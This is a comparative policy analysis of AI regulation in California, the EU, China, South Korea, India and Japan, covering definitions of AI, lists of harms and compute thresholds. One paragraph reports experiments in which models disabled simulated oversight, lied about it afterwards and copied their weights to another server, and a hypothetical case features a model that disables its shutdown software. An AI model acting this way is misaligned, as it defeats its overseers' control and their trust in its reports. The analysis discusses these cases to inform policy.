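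California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns.

The link between the California report and this law is well documented. The California Assembly wrote in its analysis that the bill "seeks to implement the recommendations" of the expert group. In its findings, the legislature cited the report and testimony from its own hearings as evidence of advances that could pose catastrophic risks (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). The California Governor's Office (2025) described the law as "responsive to the recommendations in the report". The timing also fits, since Wiener's bill originally dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster,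 and he added the main transparency duties in July 2025, a few weeks after the experts finished.

But other sources also shaped SB 53. In a press release from the California Senate, Wiener said it "codifies" voluntary commitments that several developers had already made. Two of its measures, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report safety incidents, were already in the vetoed SB 1047. The experts gave legislators reasons to keep these measures and to choose a lighter version of the earlier bill.

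SB 53 is also weaker than the report on outside evaluation. Bommasani and colleagues consider such evaluation a key instrument, but the law only requires developers to describe how far they used outside evaluators, not to hire any.

The international report's influence is therefore indirect. California used it to describe the risks and explain why waiting could be dangerous, but the choice of disclosure came from the state's own experts, its politicians and existing company practice.

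SB 53 may not survive unchanged. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs the Commerce Secretary to identify "onerous" state AI laws and the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them. According to the University of Turku, the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The president can have his lawyers challenge state laws in court, but only Congress can pass a general law that displaces them, which the Senate has so far been reluctant to do.

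### China

China nominated an adviser to the International AI Safety Report, but its most detailed official account of AI risk is its own AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, publishes the framework.

The first version appeared on 9 September 2024 and Framework 2.0 a year later. The committee works closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator uses the committee's technical expertise and the framework's regular updates to keep its influence over AI policy. Scientific assessment is therefore much closer to the regulator than in the EU, where the experts who advise the Commission on models are formally independent.

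Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read Framework 2.0 as a roadmap for future standards. They find growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. The abuse of open-source models matters particularly to China because many of its leading developers publish their models for anyone to download. TC260, the committee that published the framework, also gives technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, from design to use (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*).

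Loss of control is more prominent than before. The committee added a principle that combines trustworthy applications with preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap" in a commentary on the regulator's website. He argued that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control (China Daily (2025)).

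Wang wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Western researchers worried about loss of control would recognise the last aim. Social stability is a broader, more political aim, which the Chinese government also uses to justify controls on what people may publish. The framework can therefore support both technical work on runaway AI agents and restrictions on speech that a democratic government would not accept.

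The Chinese government's reasons for adopting the new principle predate the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out eight months before the principle. In October 2023, the government's Global AI Governance Initiative called for AI to remain under human control, and the next month the government signed the Bletchley Declaration. The committee also warned of AI that might become uncontrollable in the 2024 version of the framework. The interim edition of the international report had appeared by then, and Chinese experts knew of that work, so it may have had some influence, though the resemblance alone cannot establish this.

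National documents have also influenced the reports. Bengio and colleagues discuss Framework 2.0 in their 2026 edition, so a national document setting out a view of AI risk became part of the evidence on governance that other countries receive.

Framework 2.0 is not binding. The committee can turn its recommendations into standards, and regulators can use those standards when they apply the law. The binding rules come separately and in small steps, as the University of Turku describes. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law brought AI into national legislation on 1 January 2026 and calls for stronger risk assessment. In April, ten departments issued a trial guideline that requires organisations working on AI to set up ethics committees. Systems that can influence public opinion, affect people's emotions or make their own decisions in safety-critical areas need an expert review organised by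 government departments. Separate rules on AI companions took effect in July.

Most of these rules cover particular services and their effects on users. They address loss of control only partly, mainly through the review of autonomous decisions. China has been faster to recognise this risk in an official framework than to regulate it. Even so, its policy is inconsistent with President Trump's claim in September 2026 that China, like him, wants to leave AI "exactly where it is".

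### South Korea, India and Japan

South Korea has chosen a general law, the AI Basic Act, which has been in force since 22 January 2026 and combines support for the industry with duties for companies. Providers must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and must meet further duties for "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care, energy and lending. Developers must also manage the safety risks of models whose training compute passes a threshold.

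South Korea had close contact with the international evidence. It co-hosted the Seoul summit of May 2024, for which the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report was published, and it nominated an adviser to the 2026 edition. But the National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, about a month before the first full edition came out, so legislators could have used only the interim edition. The government wrote the detailed rules later and could have drawn on the full report.

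The structure of South Korea's Act, with duties for both risky uses and very large models, looks more like the EU's AI Act. The EU finished its law several months earlier, so South Korea could plausibly have drawn on it. The resemblance is only suggestive, though, because South Korean legislators had been debating their own AI bills for years. The country also has an AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 and can supply evidence for later changes.

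India has so far preferred guidance to a general AI law. In its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, the government argued that existing laws can deal with many AI risks and that new legislation should wait until there are clear gaps. India nominated an adviser to the International AI Safety Report and hosted the February 2026 summit for which the second edition was published, but in responding to the evidence dilemma it gives more weight to the risk of acting too early. It regulates narrower problems where harm is already visible. In February 2026, for example, it amended its internet rules to require labels on synthetic media. This approach suits a country that wants wide adoption of AI, though it gives officials little power over a foreign developer whose model has not yet caused harm.

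Japan passed a law in May 2025 mainly to promote AI research and use. The law sets no fines, but the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, and it expects businesses to cooperate. Japan nominated an adviser to the international report and has had an AI Safety Institute since February 2024, but much of its approach is older than the report. During its G7 presidency in 2023, it led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The government assumes that companies will follow official guidance without the threat of a penalty. This may hold for Japanese firms that deal with the same ministries for decades, but is less certain for an American developer with few staff in Tokyo.

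### The countries compared

In the table, "the report" means the International AI Safety Report. "Unclear" means that a link is possible but not established.

| Government | Helped to write the report? | Cites it in official texts? | Did a finding become a rule? | Own science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes; launched it and shares the secretariat | Not in the Prime Minister's announcement of November 2026 | No frontier AI law; voluntary standards in preparation | AI Security Institute's model tests |
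| United States (federal) | No nominee; officials commented on drafts | Declined to sign the 2026 edition | No general law; voluntary agreements | CAISSI and NIST |
| California | No official role; shared authors | Yes, at length in the state's expert report | Yes, indirectly, through SB 53 | Expert group convened by the governor |
| China | Yes, through a nominee | Unclear; the 2026 edition discusses Framework 2.0 | Unclear; Framework 2.0 is not binding | TC260 and Chinese laboratories |
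| South Korea | Yes, through a nominee | Unclear | Unclear; the Act came before the first full edition | AI Safety Institute |
| India | Yes, through a nominee | Unclear | Unclear; mainly guidance and existing laws | Government committees and a safety institute |
| Japan | Yes, through a nominee | Unclear | Unclear; a promotion law without fines | AI Safety Institute |

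## What counts as AI and which harms count

Some of the differences between countries come from how they define terms. One legislature may regulate a tool as AI while another treats it as ordinary software, and a harm that one regulator must prevent may not appear in another country's law. "Systemic risk" is a central term in both the AI Act and the International AI Safety Report, but it has two nearly opposite meanings.

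### Definitions of AI

Many official definitions of AI derive from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD, an organisation of mainly high-income countries, adopted it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its members defined an "AI system" rather than AI in general because policymakers find a system easier to work with. They revised the definition in November 2023, and the EU's legislators used most of the new wording in the AI Act. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adapted it more freely in July 2026.

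| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 | UN Panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" | "Explicit or implicit" | Not mentioned |
| Autonomy | Systems "are designed to operate" with varying levels | Systems "vary" in their levels | Systems are "designed to operate" with varying levels | "Varying degrees" |
| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | Systems vary in it after deployment | A system "may exhibit" it after deployment | "Varying degrees" |
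| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds content | Same as OECD 2023 | Adds actions |
| What the system does | Makes these outputs | Infers how to generate outputs | Infers how to generate outputs | Perceives, learns, acts and infers |

Small changes in wording can decide whether a product counts as AI. The OECD added "content" to its definition to make clear that it covers generative systems. The word "may" in the AI Act means that a system counts even if it never changes after release. Only the UN Panel mentions actions, but the OECD's 2023 definition and the AI Act introduce their lists of outputs with "such as", so they can also cover an agent that deletes files or books flights.

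Programs that follow hand-written rules are harder to classify. The OECD's *What is AI?*, a guide to the revised definition, includes the example of a driving system with a rule that it must stop at a red light. The recitals of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. The UN Panel describes modern AI as learning from data, which also fits such programs poorly. Software that scores job applicants by a long set of hand-written rules could therefore be AI for the OECD but probably not for the EU, although the effect on a rejected applicant would be much the same.

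Definitions of "general-purpose" AI vary too. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt it to many tasks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use the ability to generate language, images or video as a criterion, so AlphaFold 3 probably falls outside the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

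### The role of developers in the definitions

The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that successive definitions of AI have obscured the people who build it. He finds two references to them in the OECD's 2019 text, which has humans defining the objectives and somebody designing the system. The OECD removed both in 2023. The EU's legislators restored "designed", but the UN Panel dropped it again, along with any mention of objectives. Salvaggio also objects to the Panel's description of machines that "perceive, learn and act" and gain "experience", because it emphasizes what the system does over the people who made it do so. He expects governments to overlook those people in their policies too.

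He notes that the word "human" does not appear in the Panel's definition, which is true of the sentences he quotes. In the next sentence, the Panel describes models as learning from "human cultural traces" such as texts and images, but this refers to the people who produced the data, not the developers, so his point stands.

The OECD dropped "human-defined" from its definition of AI because AI systems can learn new objectives, according to Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation*. For example, engineers who train a language model on human writing may not know which objectives are implicit in the data. Under the old wording, a developer could have argued that a system pursuing a goal nobody had defined was not legally AI. The new definition makes it harder for companies to avoid responsibility in this way.

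Salvaggio also gives too much weight to a single definition, because a law can define a technology without mentioning liability and still hold its manufacturer liable. The OECD defines "AI actors" as the people and organisations that play an active part in a system's life, and addresses its principles to them. In May 2024, six months after removing "human-defined", it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD explains in its guide that it left liability out of the definition on purpose, and that responsibility ultimately rests with humans. The AI Act likewise defines "providers" and "deployers" and places its duties on them.

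The criticism is more convincing for the UN Panel's report, which creates no duties and so has no list of responsible parties beside its definition. A government that copied the definition into its first AI law would have to add those parties itself. The report does address developers elsewhere, though. Salvaggio himself quotes its statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. The Panel also writes that private firms make many decisions about training data, safeguards and release internally.

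Salvaggio is more convincing when he objects that the Panel takes its examples of harm mostly from language models and its examples of benefit from other kinds of AI. General-purpose systems are the report's main topic, yet several of its best success stories, such as eye screening in India, involve specialised tools. A health minister who bought a chatbot because of those results would be relying on evidence about a different technology.

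### Two meanings of systemic risk

Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm comes about. In malicious use, someone intends the harm. In a malfunction, the system fails or behaves in ways its developer or user did not intend. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society and can arise even if every system works properly. The 2026 edition discusses two, the effects on the labour market and on human autonomy (people's ability to form their own beliefs and act on them).

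One study in the report illustrates the risk to autonomy. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, clinicians' rate of detecting tumours during colonoscopies was 6 percent lower after several months of working with AI assistance. The clinicians may have lost some of their skill because the tool was good enough to rely on, a harm that requires neither an attacker nor a defect.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk differently from the report by Bengio and colleagues. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The report's glossary defines systemic risks as those that come from changes in behaviour, organisations or society "rather than directly from AI capabilities".

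The table shows where the report places the four systemic risks that every signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must assess.

| Systemic risk in the EU Code | Category in the International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Malicious use (the chapter covers only biological and chemical risks) |
| Cyber offence | Malicious use |
| Harmful manipulation | Malicious use |
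| Loss of control | Malfunctions |

None of the four counts as a systemic risk in the report. Bengio and colleagues warn about the difference in a footnote and in the glossary, but an official who reads only a summary will probably miss both.

The confusion can cause mistakes. A compliance officer preparing an assessment under the Code might read the report's chapter on systemic risks, which covers jobs and AI companions, and miss the chapters on pathogens and hacking. A member of parliament might hear that EU law requires developers to reduce systemic risk and conclude that it already protects workers from automation.

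A reader could also misjudge the strength of the evidence by applying a finding about one harm to another. Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment so far, but they also found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyberattacks. A lobbyist could cite the employment finding against the Code as a lack of evidence for systemic risk, although employment figures don't measure the risk of cyberattacks.

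The two meanings can overlap in some cases. Signatories to the Code must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, lists major accidents and harm to democratic processes among the examples. A developer could therefore examine job losses under the Code, but it would treat them as systemic only if they were specific to its model's high-impact capabilities. That is difficult to show when thousands of employers use products from several companies.

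### The national lists

California's SB 53 has the most precise threshold. The legislature defined a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

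- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is much wider in scope. It divides risks into three groups. Risks inherent in the technology include biased and unreliable outputs. Risks that arise when people apply it include cyberattacks, the spread of knowledge about weapons, and the manipulation of public opinion. "Derivative" risks to society and the environment range from lost jobs and emotional dependence on humanlike systems to AI that gains resources, copies itself and competes with people for control.

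South Korea's AI Basic Act regulates "high-impact" AI, which it defines as systems that operate in a listed field and may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The fields include drinking water, nuclear facilities, health care, transport, hiring, lending, school assessment and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. The act sets separate safety duties for very large models.

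Britain has no statutory list, but the government indicated its priorities when it replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to work on loss of control after the name change.

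### Four harms under eight schemes

Four hypothetical cases show how much these lists differ. In the first, a recruitment program ranks women below equally qualified men. In the second, an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and locks its records. In the third, employers replace several hundred thousand office workers with AI over three years. In the fourth, a model in a developer's laboratory disables the software that would shut it down, but nobody is hurt.

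| Scheme | Biased hiring tool | Cyberattack by an agent | Mass job loss | Model that resists shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Outside its scope | Malicious use or malfunction | Systemic risk | Malfunction |
| UN Panel | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | High-risk | No category | No category | Only through the duty to allow human oversight |
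| EU Code of Practice | Possible, but hard to establish | Cyber offence, if the model could enable large-scale attacks | Possible, but hard to establish | Loss of control |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Covered above the harm threshold | Not covered | Covered if it could lead to harm above the threshold |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact | Only through duties for very large models | Not covered | Only through duties for very large models |
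| UK AI Security Institute | Outside its focus | Central to its work | Outside its focus | Part of its work |

The EU and South Korea both list recruitment among the uses of AI that carry specific duties, so the provider of a hiring tool will have duties in both places once the EU's postponed rules apply. Bengio and colleagues don't cover hiring tools, because their report is limited to general-purpose AI and its 2026 edition dropped bias. California's SB 53 doesn't apply either, since even discrimination against 10,000 applicants would cause no deaths, serious injuries or property damage. Harms that an AI safety law leaves out can still be illegal under other laws. Rejected applicants in California, for example, can use the state's anti-discrimination law.

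The International AI Safety Report classifies the cyberattack by what people intended. It is malicious use if a criminal sent the agent, but a malfunction if an administrator gave the agent a harmless task and it broke into the hospital on its own. California's law makes a similar distinction, but its clause on cyberattacks applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it would not cover an attack in which a criminal approved every step. An attack that closed one hospital for a week and cost $30 million would also be far below the damage threshold. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not cover the attacking agent, though providers must protect high-risk medical systems against such attacks.

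The AI Act treats a program that helps an employer decide whom to dismiss as high-risk, but it has no special category for a program that replaces a whole department. SB 53 excludes such job losses because they build up over years and wages are not property damage. Only the two international reports and China's framework clearly include them, and none of these documents binds an employer. This gap exists partly because economists disagree about how many workers will lose out, although Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies involve tasks that AI could affect. Testing a model before release also cannot show a developer how thousands of firms will reorganise their offices. Governments would mostly have to respond to job losses through taxes, training and labour law.

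A model that resists shutdown is a difficult case for any law that applies only after an injury. Laboratory experiments have already produced simple versions of this behaviour. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In the same study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to a new server. In research published before December 2025, however, models could not reliably complete other steps needed to keep running outside a laboratory, such as passing identity checks to rent computers.

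The Code covers this case directly by requiring developers to look for such behaviour before it causes harm. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require human oversight, for instance through a stop button, but they are less suited to a model that might interfere with the button. SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers would therefore not normally have to report a laboratory experiment of the kind described above.

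How serious the case is depends on where the model runs. Bengio and colleagues point to how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the model can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot that ignores a stop command is a nuisance, whereas an agent with access to a cloud provider's servers could use them to copy itself. None of the lists of high-risk uses captures this difference well, because they classify a system by its field of use and pay less attention to its access and permissions.

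### What each list assumes

*Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (Sharma, Koysev and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU's approach as rights-based and precautionary, the American approach as market-driven, and the Chinese approach as state-centred. The lists of harms only partly support these labels.

The label "rights-based" fits the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, many of which concern decisions about a person, such as an applicant, a borrower or a migrant. South Korea's list is based largely on the same idea, with infrastructure added. The Code's four mandatory risks have more to do with public security, because they concern attacks and accidents that could harm very many people at once. The same is true of SB 53, which is why California fits the American label badly. Its legislature set preventive duties for developers instead of relying on the market and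 later lawsuits.

The EU also considers harm to the market. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues quote the AI Act's definition of systemic risk up to "having a significant impact". The Act continues "on the Union market", and mentions health, safety and rights only after that. The legislators relied mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, so they had to present even the most dangerous models partly as a trade problem. For the US federal government, harm from AI mostly counts when an existing law recognises it, for example when a company misleads consumers or a lender discriminates.

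China's framework assumes that the state should protect social order as well as individuals. It lists challenges to the existing social order as a risk of AI, a category that could cover political speech as well as mass fraud.

The UN Panel gives development more weight than it gets in any of the other lists. Its members consider it a harm to miss out on AI or to depend on foreign systems that a country cannot inspect or adapt. A developer that released no model in Africa would create few risks under SB 53 or the Code, but it would widen the gap the Panel describes.

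Lists also depend on what their drafters thought of. Sharma and colleagues examined programs that divide scarce computing time among researchers. A scientist whom such a program repeatedly turns down may lose their career, yet the AI Act does not list this use. American institutions rely on their own policies, and China's rules apply only indirectly. The EU could interpret the Act to classify such programs as high-risk, but neither the scientist nor the provider can be sure in advance that it will.

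### The case for narrow and wide lists

A narrow list of harms is easier to enforce. A developer that must assess four named risks knows which tests to prepare, and an official can quickly see if one is missing. Under a broad duty to prevent harm to society, neither would know what the assessment had to cover, and a company could fill its report with minor risks that are easy to manage. A narrow list also limits the state, which can use safety law to suppress criticism if "social order" counts as a safety matter.

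Numerical limits such as California's make the law more certain but somewhat arbitrary. SB 53 counts a risk of 51 deaths but not a risk of 50, and no scientific finding explains why. Still, a court can apply the number, and smaller businesses and researchers can see from it that legislators are not aiming at ordinary software faults.

The main argument for wide lists of harms is that they cover what people already suffer. The UN Panel reports that sexual deepfakes disproportionately harm women and children, and that chatbots which reinforce users' beliefs, accurate or not, have been linked to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Few such incidents would involve more than 50 victims, and many do not require a frontier model.

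The narrow lists, by contrast, mostly cover dangers with thinner evidence. Of the Code's four risks, Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence only for cybersecurity. They describe AI manipulation as documented but not yet widespread, say it is hard to assess how much AI helps with biological weapons, and consider loss of control beyond the abilities of current systems. Because a court can compensate a rejected applicant but cannot undo a pandemic, legislators can justify the selection by the severity of the possible harm, though not by the number of victims so far.

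The breadth of a list of harms also matters more for some duties than for others. It would be nearly impossible for a developer to prevent every harm on a broad list, but reporting those harms would be much easier and would help fill the gaps in the evidence. SB 53 is narrow for both prevention and reporting, so California will learn little about everyday harm from the reports it receives under the law. A separate California law, SB 243, addresses some of that harm by requiring operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. Several narrow laws can together cover much of what a broad list would, but legislators have to notice each harm before they can write a law about it.

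## When a rule applies and how much proof it needs

A law needs a trigger, meaning a fact that brings its duties into force, because a list of harms alone does not tell a developer whether those duties apply. In the EU's rules for high-risk systems, the trigger is the product's purpose. For the most capable models, legislators have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training, and some have added the developer's revenue. Neither figure measures danger directly, but an official can check both without first proving that a particular model could hurt anyone. The choice of trigger therefore also largely determines who has to prove what.

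### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate the training compute of a large language model with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct that prediction, which gives the factor of six. The result is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the computer's basic calculations.

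The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Providers can also calculate from their hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

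Deciding what to count is harder. Providers must generally include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning and the production of non-public synthetic data, even samples that the developer discards. They can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model. Because the parent's training is excluded, a small model that learns from a larger one's outputs, a process called distillation, may acquire much of the parent's ability while its own total stays low.

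### The EU's presumption

The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. It allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and therefore systemic risk, which brings it under stricter rules. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, still contains this number. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate their use before the main training run, and it may therefore receive a notice before the model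 exists.

The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It cannot rely on its safeguards, so a provider whose model could help to make a weapon stays under the stricter rules even if the model refuses all such requests. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

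Below 10^25 FLOP, the burden of proof moves to the Commission. It can designate a model as having systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the EU scientific panel. The criteria include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

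A company that modifies somebody else's model can also become a provider. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission assumes that it does if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

### Thresholds in the United States and South Korea

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. According to the text in AGORA, the total includes operations used in later fine-tuning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model and intends to use that much computation on it. It counts as a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

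All frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies "behind the frontier", but a company's revenue does not show whether it is behind the frontier.

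New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As first enacted, it defined the developers it covered by the cost of their compute, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The legislature then replaced that definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text has the same two figures as SB 53 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

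The two states still differ on how much evidence of an incident a developer needs before it must report. California gives developers 15 days from discovering the incident. New York gives them 72 hours, which can start once they know enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so they may have to report before finishing their own investigation.

Members of Congress have proposed similar national triggers. The FRONTIER Act would keep the 10^26 figure but sort developers by their spending on AI over 36 months (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). For what appears to be the same bill, the tracking site PolicyRisk puts the lower tier at $1 billion in spending and more than $50 million in revenue. The draft Great American AI Act uses California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue (Cybersecurity Dive).

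South Korea's threshold is less certain. The one in force is probably 10^26 FLOP, but accounts do not fully agree. The science ministry's notice on the decree that accompanies the AI Basic Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP or more, counting the total used in training (Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026)). The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* instead gives the figure as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed. In December 2025 the ministry said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted and suspend fines for a time (Yoo's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025)). The decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. However, Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) describes the signed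 version as leaving out provisions that the government had announced earlier, including some on safety.

### Two models under four laws

Two hypothetical models show how the thresholds work. Model A has 400 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Model B has a trillion parameters and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. Both are dense models offered in all four places.

- Model A: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP
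- Model B: 6 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

Model A would take about 84 days to train on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and running at half that speed on average. Model B would take the same time on 50,000 of these chips. A 30 percent error would not move either result across a threshold.

| Law | Trigger | Model A, any revenue | Model B, developer revenue of $200 million | Model B, developer revenue of $2 billion |
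|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to have systemic risk | Presumed to have systemic risk | Presumed to have systemic risk |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for full duties | Not covered | Basic duties | Full duties |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as California | Not covered | Basic duties | Full duties |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP, if the decree kept the drafted figure | No duties based on compute | Safety duties | Safety duties |

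Model A falls under the strict rules only in the EU. Its developer could argue that the model is well behind the leading models, and the Commission would consider that its compute is only 3.6 times the threshold. The same argument would be much harder to make for Model B, whose compute is 18 times the threshold.

The revenue test treats two developers differently even though their models are equally dangerous. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company with $200 million in revenue would need investors to pay for Model B. Some companies are in this position, because a new laboratory can raise billions before it sells much. In California, such a company would not have to publish a safety framework. In New York, it would have duties but face no civil penalty under the penalty clause, which names only large developers. The rule on affiliates does stop a rich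 company from avoiding the test by putting its model into a small subsidiary. The spending test in the FRONTIER Act would fit new laboratories better, although one with almost no revenue would still fall outside the large-developer tier if PolicyRisk's figures are right.

Whether a model crosses the EU threshold can depend as much on its design as on its size. If a developer built a "sparse" version of Model B that used only a twentieth of its parameters for each token, training it would take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is just below the threshold, so an estimate within the permitted error could fall on either side.

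Later work on a model can also change the result. Model A's developer would come under SB 53 if it used more than 6.4 × 10^25 additional operations for further training, nearly twice the original amount. If an outside company modified Model A using more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the original training compute, the Commission would normally treat that company as the new provider. California's definition has no such minimum, so it is unclear whether a company that makes a small change to another developer's frontier model has itself trained one.

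### Compute as a measure of danger

The strongest case for compute thresholds is practical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that developers can estimate compute before training, and that outsiders such as cloud companies may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets. Training costs also rise with compute, so a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. Researchers have found that models generally become more capable with more training compute. A capability test would be closer to what regulators care about, but it can't be run before the model is trained.

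That relationship has weakened, however. Erben and colleagues give several reasons:

- Better training methods produce the same ability with less compute.
- Developers increasingly improve a model after its main training run, sometimes with data from other models, and frequent updates make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.
- Some models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, perform better when they use more computation to answer a question. This does not appear in the training total.

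A user who lets Model A work on a problem for an hour may get a much better answer than one who lets it work for a few seconds, but the law classifies the model the same way in both cases.

As technology improves, a fixed compute threshold can miss dangerous models and cover more ordinary ones. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24 after four years, below even the EU's threshold. Cheaper computing also lets more companies train ordinary models above the threshold. Raising it would exempt those models but miss more of the efficient, dangerous ones.

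The EU partly remedies each problem by letting providers rebut the presumption and letting the Commission designate smaller models. Both remedies take staff and time. California's legislature would have to change SB 53 to cover a model below 10^26 operations. The legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller companies' models might one day need "additional legislation".

### Plans to revise the thresholds

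Erben and colleagues recommend using a compute threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it regularly so that it continues to do so. At the end of 2024, the European Commission wrote that only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

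The Commission could change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. If the threshold rose to 10^26, the EU would match California, New York and probably South Korea, but the presumption would no longer apply to Model A. A company that has already trained a model between the two figures would benefit, while one that had invested in compliance might resent the change.

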